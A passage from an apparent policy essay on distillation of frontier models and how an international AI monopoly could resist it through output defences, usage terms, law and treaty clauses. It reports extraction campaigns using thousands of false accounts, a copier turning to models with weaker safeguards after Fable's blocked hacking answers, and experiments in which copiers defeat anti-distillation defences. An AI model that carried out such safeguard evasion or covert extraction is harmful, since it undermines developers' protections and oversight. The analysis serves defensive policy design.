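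There may also be no single main reason, because the causes depend on one another. A teacher model's answers are of limited use without a strong base model and enough computing power for reinforcement learning. A company with both would still advance more slowly if it had to find every good answer itself. If removing either the answers or the computing power would reopen most of the gap, either could be called the main reason.

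Controlled experiments support the more modest view. In the coding and agent experiments described earlier, students closed at most about two thirds of the gap with their teachers. Alibaba or Moonshot might do better with larger students and further reinforcement learning, but the results give no reason to think that training on answers alone could produce a model like Kimi K3. Reuters likewise reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

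If Anthropic's newer defences keep working as well as its early evidence suggests, and other American companies achieve something similar, the official's view implies that Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027. If distillation is only one factor among several, the lag should grow less. A growing lag will be hard to attribute to the defences alone, because in November 2026 the US government also announced further restrictions on chip sales to China.

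### How a treaty monopoly would differ

The companies accused of these campaigns are all AI developers with their own base models, large numbers of chips and engineers who have trained several generations of models. They added distillation to these resources. Under a treaty like the one proposed for MAGIC, no independent frontier laboratory could lawfully exist, so a recipient of shared outputs would have to start from an older open-weight base model, with less computing power and fewer people with recent experience training models.

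The dispute over why the gap narrowed therefore matters a great deal for treaty design. If the two people who spoke to Reuters about Chinese developers are right, a treaty would remove most of what lets Chinese companies keep up, and copies would probably fall much further behind than Kimi and Qwen are now. If the American official is right, the treaty would remove the minor causes and provide the main one to every member. In either case, the first few years would be the most dangerous, because today's companies' engineers, chips and base models would not disappear when the treaty took effect.

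Access, by contrast, would become easier. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the Chinese companies needed thousands of false accounts to reach it. A monopoly developer that shared its models with every member would give future distillers authorized access. If 10,000 programmers in a member state each had agents sending the model 200 requests per working day, they would produce 2 million exchanges a day and pass Alibaba's 151 million in about 15 weeks. These numbers are illustrative, but agents already take many steps for each instruction from a person. The exchanges would also contain the kind of material Alibaba was after, long software tasks carried out by a very capable model. Distillers would not need false accounts to collect it, so the developer would lose one of the clearest signs of the campaigns against Claude.

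Lawful access would weaken some motives for copying but not all of them. A company that can use the best model cheaply has less reason to build an imitation, and under the treaty it might have no legal market for one. The Chinese military unit, however, could get answers from GPT-3.5 but couldn't send classified material to a foreign company. Defence ministries and intelligence services in every member state would have the same problem with an international developer, however generous the terms, and they are also the recipients most able to keep a training project secret.

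One advantage a monopoly would have over today's companies is that copiers would have only one developer to copy from. Zhipu first tried to get solutions to hacking problems from Fable, Anthropic's most capable publicly available model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, because they judged both models' safeguards to be weaker. A monopoly could prevent this search for the least protected model by applying the same protection to everything it shares, including its older models. A copier that failed there would have no comparable model to try.

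The monopoly developer could also hold back its best model without losing customers to a competitor. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. This is to be expected, since companies cannot easily collect answers from a model they cannot reach. But a commercial developer that restricts its best model gives up revenue and risks losing customers to a rival more willing to release its own, while a monopoly developer would mainly have to justify the restriction to member states that were promised a share of the benefits.

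## Choosing what the shared service reveals

The monopoly developer has to choose which model it shares and how much of that model's reasoning users can see. Restricting either gives copiers less to train on, but it usually makes the service worse for the people it is supposed to help, so a designer needs to know how much protection each restriction provides.

### Forms of access, from most to least revealing

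| What the developer shares | What a copier can collect | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model itself | Nothing |
| Answers with full reasoning traces | Every step of the working | Independence, since the developer can read requests and withdraw the service |
| Answers with summarised reasoning | The main steps | Also the chance to check every step |
| Final answers only | The result, and any working that forms part of it | Also most explanations |
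| A narrow service, such as prescription warnings | Results in one field | Every other use |
| An older model | Whatever the older model can do | The newest abilities |

The older model comes last because it limits what there is to copy, but the developer still has to pick one of the other forms for its output. An older model that shows full reasoning traces could easily leak more than a newer one that only gives fixed warnings.

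The order is most reliable for tasks like the clinic's boxes, where the answer is "43" and everything else is working. In proofs and programs, the answer is harder to separate from the working. Javaheri and colleagues point out that removing steps from a proof would harm a researcher and a copier alike. A software agent also has to send its commands to the user's computer to do anything, so a service that hid all its reasoning would still give the user a record of every action.

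Small features of an API matter too. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that APIs used to commonly return word probabilities, but many providers have since restricted them. Anthropic used to let users write the opening words of Claude's answer, which helps keep answers in a set format. It removed that feature from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards, while DeepSeek still offers it.

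OpenAI and Anthropic both hide their models' full reasoning and show users a summary. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that summarising can introduce false statements and obscure important logical steps. A doctor checking how the model arrived at a dose might therefore be checking a step the model never took. But summaries can also keep memorised passwords and similar secrets from reaching users.

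A narrow service leaks much less only if it restricts the form of its answers as well as their subject. Anthropic found that copies gain general reasoning even from exchanges on unrelated subjects, so a student model trained only on answers about crop diseases could still learn how to weigh evidence. Fixing the form caps how much information the answers can carry. Suppose the health ministry gets a service that checks prescriptions and returns one of four warnings. Each answer carries at most two bits, so ten million answers carry at most 2.5 megabytes, while the five billion words in the ministry's archive would fill about 30 gigabytes. These figures are illustrative. The ministry could still train a small model to give the same warnings, but that model would learn little else.

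Sharing only an older model also preserves some of the developer's lead during a long pause, because copiers would have to close the remaining gap with their own reinforcement learning.

### Keeping the best model back

Anthropic's Mythos models are the clearest case of a developer withholding its best work from the general public. Anthropic has observed no attempts to distil them, but an approved user could have saved answers for training without being noticed. Still, copying is easier to detect when a model has few users.

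A monopoly developer could go further and let only its own staff run the best model, on problems that members submit. Members would receive only the results. Somebody would then have to decide whose problems came first, and a problem that nobody thought worth submitting would stay unsolved.

Fable 5 is public, but Anthropic withholds its advanced hacking ability, so Zhipu turned to less guarded models. Javaheri and colleagues consider this kind of restriction sensible because it makes the model less useful in only one field. But general reasoning learned from Fable's other answers might still make a copy better at hacking.

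Blocking by subject is harder where honest and harmful requests look alike. Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and to redesign other toxins, for largely medical purposes. Its biology filter let most of this work through by design, because the filter is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biology abilities only through programmes for trusted users. A monopoly developer would have to decide which members' laboratories to trust, which could be harder to agree on than a list of forbidden subjects.

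Export controls are a blunter tool. In June 2026 the US placed Fable and Mythos under export controls, since lifted, that protected the models by shutting users out. A body that had promised its members a share of the benefits could not shut them out for long without breaking that promise. Even a short interruption would confirm the fear that Bostrom expects rival states to have, that the host country will one day cut them off. Those states would then have a reason to collect as many answers as possible while they still could.

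### How antidistillation sampling shifts the teacher's words

If the developer does show the model's working, it can try to make the text less useful for training other models while keeping it useful to readers, an approach called an output defence. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that acts on each token as the teacher generates it.

The developer doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a stand-in, a small model of its own with weights θ. It picks a task to protect and a loss ℓ(θ) that is high when the stand-in does badly at that task. If somebody trained the stand-in on a single token w from the teacher, its weights would move slightly:

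θ⁺ = θ + η ∇log p(w)

Here p(w) is the stand-in's probability for w given the text so far, and η is the size of the step. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the weights that raises log p(w) fastest. The effect on the task is the change in the loss:

Δ(w) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ)

If Δ(w) is positive, training on w makes the stand-in worse. The defence favours such tokens when the teacher chooses its next one:

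defended probability of w ∝ exp(log q(w) / T + λ Δ(w))

As before, q(w) is the teacher's ordinary probability and T is the temperature. The number λ sets the strength of the defence, and when λ is zero the teacher writes normally.

In the earlier sentence about tablets, the teacher gives "food" 70%, "water" 20% and "milk" 10%. If λΔ is −0.5 for "food", 0 for "water" and 1 for "milk", and T is 1, the defended probabilities are 47%, 22% and 30%. A copier's archive would contain "milk" three times as often as it should, although each answer would look plausible on its own.

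Calculating Δ separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, because each one needs its own gradient and its own run of the test. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For very small steps, Δ(w) / η approaches the inner product of ∇ℓ and ∇log p(w), and an inner product has the same value in either order. The developer can therefore reverse the question. It damages a copy of the stand-in once, by moving the weights a little in the direction that raises the loss, and checks which tokens the damaged copy prefers:

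Δ̂(w) = [log p(w; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(w; θ)] / ε

Here ε is a small number. One pass through the stand-in and one through its damaged copy give this estimate for the whole vocabulary.

In mathematics tests with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the defence pushed a student's score below its level before distillation, while the teacher still scored 70%. Making the teacher's choices more random did the same damage to a student only when it also lowered the teacher's score to 20%.

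At 70%, the teacher still gives more than twice as many wrong answers as it does undefended, when Hartman and colleagues measured it at 89% on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems. In their own trial of the defence, the teacher fell to 39% at a strength of λ = 0.08. Libon and colleagues kept it at 70% or more up to λ = 0.107, with the same teacher and stand-in. The difference presumably comes from details of the set-up, and it makes any single estimate of the lost accuracy hard to trust. Hartman and colleagues also found that about 59% of an average defended trace had no meaningful content, often because the teacher had started repeating itself.

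### Rewriting the working afterwards

A developer can also let the teacher write normally, then edit the trace before the user sees it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) gave each finished trace to a second model and told it to make the trace unhelpful for distillation but keep the correct final answer.

They then searched for a better instruction. In each of five rounds, one model proposed new instructions, the rewriting model applied each of them to traces for 100 problems, and the researchers trained three small stand-in students on the results. An instruction's score was the average, over the stand-ins, of

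accuracy after training on clean traces − accuracy after training on rewritten traces

The winning instruction was to use dense, technical language that a non-specialist would struggle to follow. Ma and colleagues tested it on student models that were not used in the search. In the table, MATH is a set of competition math problems.

| Student | Test | Clean traces | Rewritten traces | Answers alone |
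|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |

The teacher's score on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. But the rewriting model had 120 billion weights and the teacher had 7 billion. A monopoly developer protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting. The defence still works under these conditions, but less well. When the 7-billion-weight teacher did its own rewriting, the Llama student scored 30.2%, compared with 8.6% when the larger model did it. When the teacher and rewriter both had 120 billion weights, the student scored 19.9%, compared with 54.5% from clean traces.

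Users who read the model's reasoning would also notice the rewriting. An AI judge rated the rewritten traces almost as readable as the originals, at 3.73 out of 5 against 3.96. A nurse who wanted to know why the model had recommended a dose would probably rate them lower, because the rewriting instruction was meant to make the traces hard for such readers to follow.

### Answers without the working

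The last column of the table suggests a simpler defence: the developer might show only the answers and hide the working. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 74.9% on GSM8K after training on clean traces and 6.1% after training on answers alone. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested this defence alongside eight other configurations. The teacher had 14 billion weights and the student 7 billion, both from the Qwen family, and the student trained on answers to 10,000 requests.

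The table gives the strongest version of each defence. Jiang reports most of the drops in the teacher's performance as percentages, from which the scores here are calculated.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher, mathematics | Teacher, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% | 98.8% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% | 87.2% |
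| 30% of answers are deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% | 97.6% |
| Answers stop at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% | 98.8% |
| No reasoning | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% | 91.5% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that did the student much harm. Paraphrasing hurt honest users but not the copier, since the student can still learn from a correct answer that has been reworded. Deliberate errors slightly lowered the student's conversation score and barely affected its mathematics.

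Removing the reasoning also cut the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, which would make the service useless for mathematics. Jiang does not explain why deleting the working should make the remaining answers wrong. The teacher had its private reasoning mode switched off, so all of its working was in the visible text. A service that reasons privately and shows only the result would not necessarily lose as much accuracy, so the figure shouldn't be applied to it.

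Programming is a bigger problem for a treaty. The student learned to program as well as it did without the defences, probably because a program itself shows how the problem is solved. Jiang's test may have missed some harm to the student's learning, because it used short functions, on which the student scored around 90% under every defence. But if the result holds for larger programs, hiding the reasoning would protect mathematics much better than software, and AI research and hacking both consist largely of writing software.

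Bare answers can also be useful in a way that neither experiment tested. A student that imitates "43" learns to skip the steps, and Jiang's student ended up worse than before training. But Jiang notes that a copier could use correct answers to supervise a student that writes its own working. The copier would then be using the answers to check the student's attempts, which reinforcement learning requires.

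### How strong a copier the tests assume

Jiang deliberately assumed a simple copier that sends each request once and trains on whatever comes back. Most tests of output defences make the same assumption, and Libon and colleagues think this makes the tests' results misleading. They describe a copier by the number of requests it can send, the number of different questions it has, and the features the API offers. They don't count work done on the copier's own computers, because the developer has no control over it.

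They retested antidistillation sampling on 5,231 GSM8K questions, at five strengths that left the teacher scoring at least 70%. Basic cleaning of the collected text was enough to lift students above their score without distillation, although Savani and colleagues had found that the stronger settings pushed students below it. When the copier sent twice as many requests as there were questions, students almost fully recovered at the three mildest strengths. Students almost fully recovered at all five when the API also let users write the opening of an answer and the copier could send enough requests.

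Libon and colleagues also propose, as a fair minimum, that a copier should have as many requests as honest users need to get correct answers from the defended model. If the model is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, honest users need an average of 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, requests per question. At 50%, they need two. A stronger defence therefore requires the developer to allow more requests, which also helps copiers.

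By these measures, a treaty recipient would be well placed to copy the model. It would have lawful access, millions of genuine questions from its own officials, and years to collect answers. The developer could still choose the API's features, and removing those that help copiers most would only slightly inconvenience ordinary users.

### What survives reinforcement learning

The tests so far also stop too early. They measure students right after fine-tuning, but a serious copier would go on to reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%, and then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. The students from the two milder settings almost caught up with one trained on undefended answers, and did better than one that had not used the teacher at all. The strongest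 setting did lasting damage to the student, but it also left the teacher of little use to anyone.

Summaries failed the same test. The researchers collected summarised reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. After reinforcement learning, students trained on summaries from Claude and GPT had learned about as much as students trained on those models' full traces. No comparison was possible for Gemini. If this result holds for larger models, summaries belong next to full traces in the ranking of access forms.

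Reinforcement learning can close the gap because it can learn from occasional successes. Suppose a defence cuts a student's success rate on a hard problem from 20% of attempts to 5%. A test with one attempt per problem would suggest that the defence had removed three quarters of the ability, but in 64 attempts the student would still have a 96% chance of at least one success.

These experiments used students with at most 3 billion weights and covered only mathematics, so they can't show how well a state's much larger student would recover. They also didn't include the rewritten traces of Ma and colleagues, who tested only fine-tuning. Javaheri and colleagues expect disguising the text to fail as a defence too, if it still contains the same information. They expect only leaving information out to work, but users need that information too.

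### Cheaper and less visible defences

Later proposals reduce the cost of output defences or make them harder to notice. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, published in October, build the defence into the teacher beforehand. They train a small add-on, called an adapter, which corrects the teacher's raw scores for each possible next token:

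defended scores = original scores + δ × correction

The developer can set δ anywhere between 0 and 1 without retraining. A stand-in student is needed only while the adapter is in training. At each step the researchers temporarily make the stand-in slightly worse at imitating the teacher, then adjust the adapter towards the tokens this weakened stand-in prefers, especially where it is unsure. A second goal keeps the teacher close to its normal behaviour. The two goals often pull in different directions, so the training procedure recalculates the weight on the first one at every step:

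weight = max(0, κ − (u · a) / |a|²)

Here u is the adjustment that would preserve quality, a is the one that would hinder copying, and κ is a fixed minimum. The more u and a conflict, the more weight a gets, so that preserving quality doesn't cancel the defence.

This makes the defence much faster than antidistillation sampling. A batch of answers took 31.5 seconds, compared with 89.2 seconds under antidistillation sampling and 25.8 seconds for the undefended teacher. Protection improved only slightly. When the teacher scored 79 to 80% on GSM8K, the student scored 47.7%, compared with 50.8% under antidistillation sampling. When the copier discarded the oddest-looking fifth of the traces, the newer defence lost its advantage at the stronger settings. In a blind check of 50 defended traces, only 36 contained strictly valid reasoning.

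Ngo and Chattopadhyay go further in November and leave ordinary users' answers alone. Their defence applies only to users whom a detector has flagged. It builds on the finding that much of what a student gains from a trace comes from its style. The researchers have the teacher answer 200 problems plainly and again in a chosen style, and average the difference in its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. Adding that difference back while the teacher writes shifts its style:

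new activation = old activation + α × (size of old activation) × v

Here v is the average difference, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. The four styles include heavy jargon, irrelevant digressions, and false starts that the teacher later corrects. The developer switches between them at random, so that a copier can't learn to recognise one.

Most students lost roughly 9 to 11% of their accuracy on GSM8K, and the strongest lost 6 to 7%. Rewriting the answers in plain language with a capable model undid the effect and made the long-winded styles easier to learn from than before. The defence also depends heavily on the detector. Students did clearly worse only when at least 75% of their training answers were altered. When half or fewer were altered, they did about as well as usual, so a developer that recognised half of a copier's traffic would gain almost nothing.

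The method of Hartman and colleagues deletes the sentences in a finished trace that later reasoning refers back to most, starting with plans, doubts and self-checks. The final answer stays the same, so the teacher's accuracy doesn't change, but students trained on the edited traces do worse. The traces also become less useful to readers. On GSM8K, an AI judge's rating of them fell from 4.89 out of 5 to 4.68 after up to five deletions, 3.12 after ten and 1.06 after thirty. Readers might not notice light deletion, but heavy deletion leaves a trace that no longer explains the answer.

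None of the main experiments in these three papers used reinforcement learning to train the students, so the September objection still applies to all of them.

Hartman and colleagues also describe an idea from *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that leaves each user's answers undisturbed. The developer links the random choices behind similar requests from different accounts. In the tablets example, each account would still get "milk" 10% of the time. But if the link were perfect, ten accounts asking at once would all get the same word. A copier that pooled their answers would then have a 90% chance of missing "milk", compared with 35% if the answers were independent. This could suit a monopoly developer that expects copiers to spread their requests over many accounts. It would give less protection against a ministry whose officials all ask different things.

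### What a monopoly could withhold

Javaheri and colleagues think competition keeps companies from adopting defences that make a model harder to use. A monopoly developer has no competitors, so it could return only fixed warnings, or share only last year's model. These restrictions would reduce its members' goodwill rather than its revenue, though, and members could leave the treaty.

Hidden defences would probably lose the developer the most goodwill. Companies already use some of these defences. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, revealed a measure that silently adds descriptions of invented tools to some sessions. A company's customers may put up with this, but a government would have good reason to doubt every other answer it had received if it learned that an international body had been feeding its hospitals digressions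 and false starts because a detector had mistaken them for users trying to copy the model. A monopoly developer would do better to withhold things openly, so that members know what they are getting.

It could also choose a different form for each use. An older model is good enough for letters and summaries. Prescription checks can return one of a fixed set of answers. For a hard scientific problem, the developer's staff can run the best model and send back the result. Members will often care more about the result than the steps behind it.

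Software agents fit none of these arrangements well. They are among the most valuable things the developer could share, and the commands and programs they write are useful training material even when all the reasoning is hidden. The developer can offer agents based on an older model, or offer its best agents and rely on rules about how recipients use the records.

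## Writing usage terms that forbid training on outputs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid their customers to train competing models on their outputs. A monopoly developer could start from these terms, but the companies wrote them for a market with rivals, and a treaty recipient is usually not a commercial competitor.

### The terms companies use now

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from accessing its models to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", or helping anyone else do so. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement forbids customers from using its models' output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such documents, reports that a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. In November, AsiaOne still described OpenAI's terms as restricting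 competing models, with exceptions. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using the service to "develop models that compete with the Services".

The scope of OpenAI's ban depends largely on the word "compete", which is missing from its list of definitions. Google once avoided this problem with a much broader ban. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) forbade customers to "develop machine learning models or related technology", which would have ruled out even building a spam filter.

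OpenAI makes two exceptions. Customers may train models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as they don't distribute or sell them, and they may customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits specialised tools for summarising, searching and extracting information but forbids general-purpose chatbots. It also forbids using answers as "training targets", which is confusing because a summariser trained on Claude's summaries would have those summaries as its targets. Google's Gemini terms list no permitted kinds of model.

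The wording of a ban also affects whether a customer may train on outputs it has archived. Anthropic's ban covers accessing the service in order to train a competitor. The health ministry in the earlier example saved its exchanges for auditors, so if it decided two years later to train on them, it could argue that it had never accessed the service for that purpose. OpenAI's ban avoids this gap because it applies to the use of the output, whatever the reason for collecting it. But OpenAI's agreement doesn't list the section containing the ban among those that continue after the agreement ends, so a former customer could argue that it was free to train on its archive. Anthropic's list of surviving sections also omits the ban, though it includes any provision that has to survive "to fulfill its essential purpose".

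### Why a buyer of transcripts escapes

OpenAI and Anthropic both hold an account holder responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what its own users do. But the companies' terms are contracts, so they don't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to them.

Suppose a consultancy uses a model for its clients, saves a million exchanges and sells the file to an AI company. The model's developer can close the consultancy's account and sue it. The AI company never accepted the developer's terms, so it has not broken them. Some legal systems let the developer sue a buyer who knowingly induced the seller to break a contract, but the developer has to prove what the buyer knew, which is hard if the file passed through several hands.

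The companies have made sales of saved answers harder to challenge by giving customers ownership of the output. OpenAI's terms restrict selling accounts and API keys but don't mention selling saved answers. Anthropic's rule against helping a third party would cover a consultancy that knew what the buyer intended, but not the buyer. This is a practical problem because Anthropic believes SenseTime and MiniMax obtained records of other people's exchanges from resellers.

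### What the law reaches without a contract

Distillation as such is not illegal, as AsiaOne's report notes. Other areas of law reach parts of what copiers do.

Copyright is a weak basis for a claim against someone who trains on a model's outputs. US courts require a human author, so most outputs probably have no copyright. Even if they did, OpenAI and Anthropic assign their rights in the output to the customer. Anthropic does this only if the customer follows its terms, so a customer who breaks them might not receive the rights, but that helps Anthropic only if the rights exist. A developer would have a better claim over text that its own staff wrote and the model reproduced, such as hidden instructions.

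Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights fit that description well, but its outputs fit it badly because they are sold to millions of customers and Anthropic's terms class them as the customer's confidential information. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether systematically collected outputs can qualify as trade secrets.

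Claims based on fraud and unauthorised access are stronger. A copier that opens thousands of accounts under false names may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. According to Just Security, a charge under this act may fit the reported campaigns more directly than a trade-secret charge, but prosecutors would probably struggle to enforce an indictment against anyone in China. Just Security also cites Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who recommended in May 2025 that Congress criminalise intentional distillation that violates terms of service.

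Under a treaty, even the fraud claim would mostly disappear. A ministry that logs in under its own name and pays its bills deceives nobody by saving the answers. If it later trains a model on them, the developer's only clear complaint is breach of contract.

### What governments have said

White House memo NSTM-4, dated 23 April 2026, promised American developers help but did not change what is lawful. The government would encourage developers to share information, help them detect extraction, and work with them on ways to hold those responsible accountable, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for specific accountability mechanisms to supplement NSTM-4.

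Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim want to add sanctions. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, would require the Commerce Department to identify foreign copiers within 180 days and publish a list. The department would then add them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them, and the president would freeze their property in the US. The president could waive either measure by certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest. The U.S. Senate's record lists no action after 5 August 2026, when Hagerty introduced the bill and it went to the Banking Committee. In April, a House committee advanced a similar bill, described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

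The Senate bill is useful to a treaty drafter because it defines the offence. Unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to train or improve another model counts as an attack if the copier gets round access controls, uses false credentials, or violates terms that specifically prohibit such training. The developer's terms would therefore help to decide who faces sanctions. But the bill protects only models whose owner is a US person, so it wouldn't protect an international developer incorporated elsewhere. Its provision on resellers covers people who supply access to an account and doesn't mention people who sell saved answers.

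Governments also want to distil models. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) notes that models refuse up to 98% of some kinds of military request, which puts pressure on agencies to train models that don't refuse. It asks Congress to state that government distillation of lawfully licensed models differs from fraudulent extraction. This distinction may be sensible in a national law, but governments are the main licensed users under a sharing treaty, so the ban would cover little if it exempted them.

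China does not accept that distillation is wrong. AsiaOne reports that in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that in September, after the joint advisory, China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and essentially neutral practice, accused the US of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US took action.

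Many people outside China also see a double standard, because American companies trained their models on other people's work without asking. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how people mocked Anthropic's February complaint. Five months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries. The settlement covered roughly 500,000 works at about $3,000 each. Anthropic also faced a case over collecting text from Reddit.

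Just Security replies that the Chinese campaigns involved deliberate deception, that authors can sue American companies in American courts, and that the US has a security interest whatever the companies did. The last point is the strongest, but it gives other countries no reason to agree.

A monopoly developer would be more exposed to the charge than Anthropic is, because it would presumably train on writing from every member state and then forbid those states to train on its model's outputs. It would do better to base the ban on its members' agreement that only one body should have such a model, rather than on ownership of the outputs. China could accept this without conceding that distillation is theft. Like distillation, uranium enrichment is a neutral technique with ordinary uses, and most countries still accept inspections of it.

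### Clauses for a monopoly developer

A monopoly developer needs both a treaty that binds states and an access agreement that binds each user. The numbers in the draft clauses are illustrative.

> Nobody may train an AI model on answers from the developer's model, or on material made from them, except as these terms permit. Training includes teaching a model to reproduce the answers, using the developer's model to grade another model's attempts, and using it to write training tasks for another model. The ban covers answers collected for any purpose and continues after access ends.

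This definition drops the word "compete" so that it covers recipients that sell nothing, such as a defence ministry that builds a secret copy for its own use. That is the sort of recipient that worries treaty designers most. The definition also names grading and task-writing, because a recipient can use either to improve a student model without training it on the shared model's answers.

The ban's breadth is also a weakness, because people publish AI-written text and anyone who trains a base model on web pages will include some of the developer's answers. The drafters could limit the ban to people who knew they were using the developer's outputs, but a copier would then claim ignorance. The BLADE Act would allow officials to infer a copier's purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, a concentration on particular abilities, coordinated accounts, or timing that matches the development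 of another model. These signs are less useful against a treaty recipient, since a software ministry, for example, would send millions of requests about programming even if it did not intend to train a model.

> A recipient may use the answers to compare and test other models. It may also train a model on the answers if that model does one registered task, has fewer than one billion weights, and is not used to train another model.

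The terms limit the student's size because very small students stay well behind, as DeepSeek's smallest one did. This limit would need regular review as training methods improve. The rule against teaching other models is meant to stop a recipient from training fifty permitted specialists and combining them into one general model.

Testing is harder to separate from training. A laboratory that compares its model with the developer's once a year is only measuring its own model. But if the laboratory trains twenty versions, compares each with the developer's model and keeps the closest match, the comparisons help shape the result. The clause permits both practices, and a rule against the second would be hard to apply.

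> Recipients may not sell, lend or give away access to the service, or collections of its answers. Recipients must delete exchanges after 90 days, except answers that are part of a patient's record, an official decision or a working program.

Google already imposes limits like these on some of its services. Developers who use its Gemini API with Google Maps may not train on the results. They may store the results for up to 90 days to evaluate how they display them, or for six months in a user's chat history. For some preview products, Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers from disclosing the output to third parties.

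Requiring deletion would only slightly slow a determined copier. The health ministry produces 40,000 exchanges per working day, so at any time it would lawfully hold about 2.5 million, more than the million that Lambert considers enough for fine-tuning. It could also train on each batch before deleting it. The rule is useful mainly because it makes keeping a large archive a breach in itself, so an inspector who found one would not have to prove that anyone had trained on it.

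It would also conflict with laws that require governments to keep records and sometimes publish them. The exception for official files partly solves this but leaves a lot of useful training material in place. A hospital can't delete the software that an agent wrote for it, and programs are among the best training examples.

> Every member state must make it an offence for anyone on its territory, including its own ministries and armed forces, to break these rules, whether or not they accepted the developer's terms.

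National law is the only one of these tools that binds someone who buys a transcript file. The offence should repeat the treaty's definition instead of referring to the developer's terms, which the BLADE Act partly does. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. If the offence depended on the terms, a monopoly developer with the same power could change the criminal law of every member state.

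Passing the law is easier than enforcing it against the state itself. A prosecutor is unlikely to charge the intelligence service with training a model that the government wanted, and may never learn that the training took place. The law would not cover buyers in countries outside the treaty, so members would also have to restrict trade in the resulting models.

> A recipient that trains a model with more than one billion weights must declare the model, keep a record of its training data, and give inspectors access to both within 14 days of a request.

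Existing contracts require much less. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their identity and their use of the service, but that duty doesn't let Anthropic examine their computers. States might accept inspections of a university or a company, but a defence ministry would object that its training data are classified and that the inspectors come from rival countries. If the treaty exempted classified projects, the recipients with the strongest motive to copy would escape inspection. Fourteen days is long enough to delete incriminating files, though honest recipients would struggle to meet a shorter deadline. Inspectors would also need a way to find undeclared models.

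> For a first breach, the recipient must delete the model and the answers used to train it. For a second breach, or for hiding the first, it loses access to the newest model for a year. A state that protects a near-equivalent copy loses its good standing. Hospitals and other essential services keep access to an older model throughout.

The graduated scale follows Just Security's advice on sanctions, which is to start with export restrictions, then target the individuals and proxy services involved, and freeze the laboratories' property only if they carry on. Each step would have clear conditions for reversing it, because the aim is to change what the laboratories do. In Forethought's plan, by contrast, a country that loses its good standing loses everything at once, a penalty so severe that members might hesitate to impose it.

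Ordinary damages would be too small to deter a state. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit either side's liability for a breach to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows, so a copier that had spent $7.6 million on answers would owe at most $7.6 million. OpenAI's agreement does not apply its limit to wilful misconduct, which would cover most deliberate copying.

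If a copy is worth $100 million to its owner and the developer has a one in five chance of catching it, the penalty has to cost the owner more than $500 million to make copying unprofitable on average. For a large state, only the loss of access or trade is likely to cost that much.

No penalty can recall a copy that has already been published. Compliance with an order to delete a model is also hard to verify, since the whole model fits on a few disks. A state that loses access to the newest model also has more reason to keep its copy.

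> A panel of three decides disputes within 60 days. The developer and the accused state each choose one member, and those two choose the third. The developer may restrict an account immediately, but must restore it after 14 days unless the panel agrees to the restriction.

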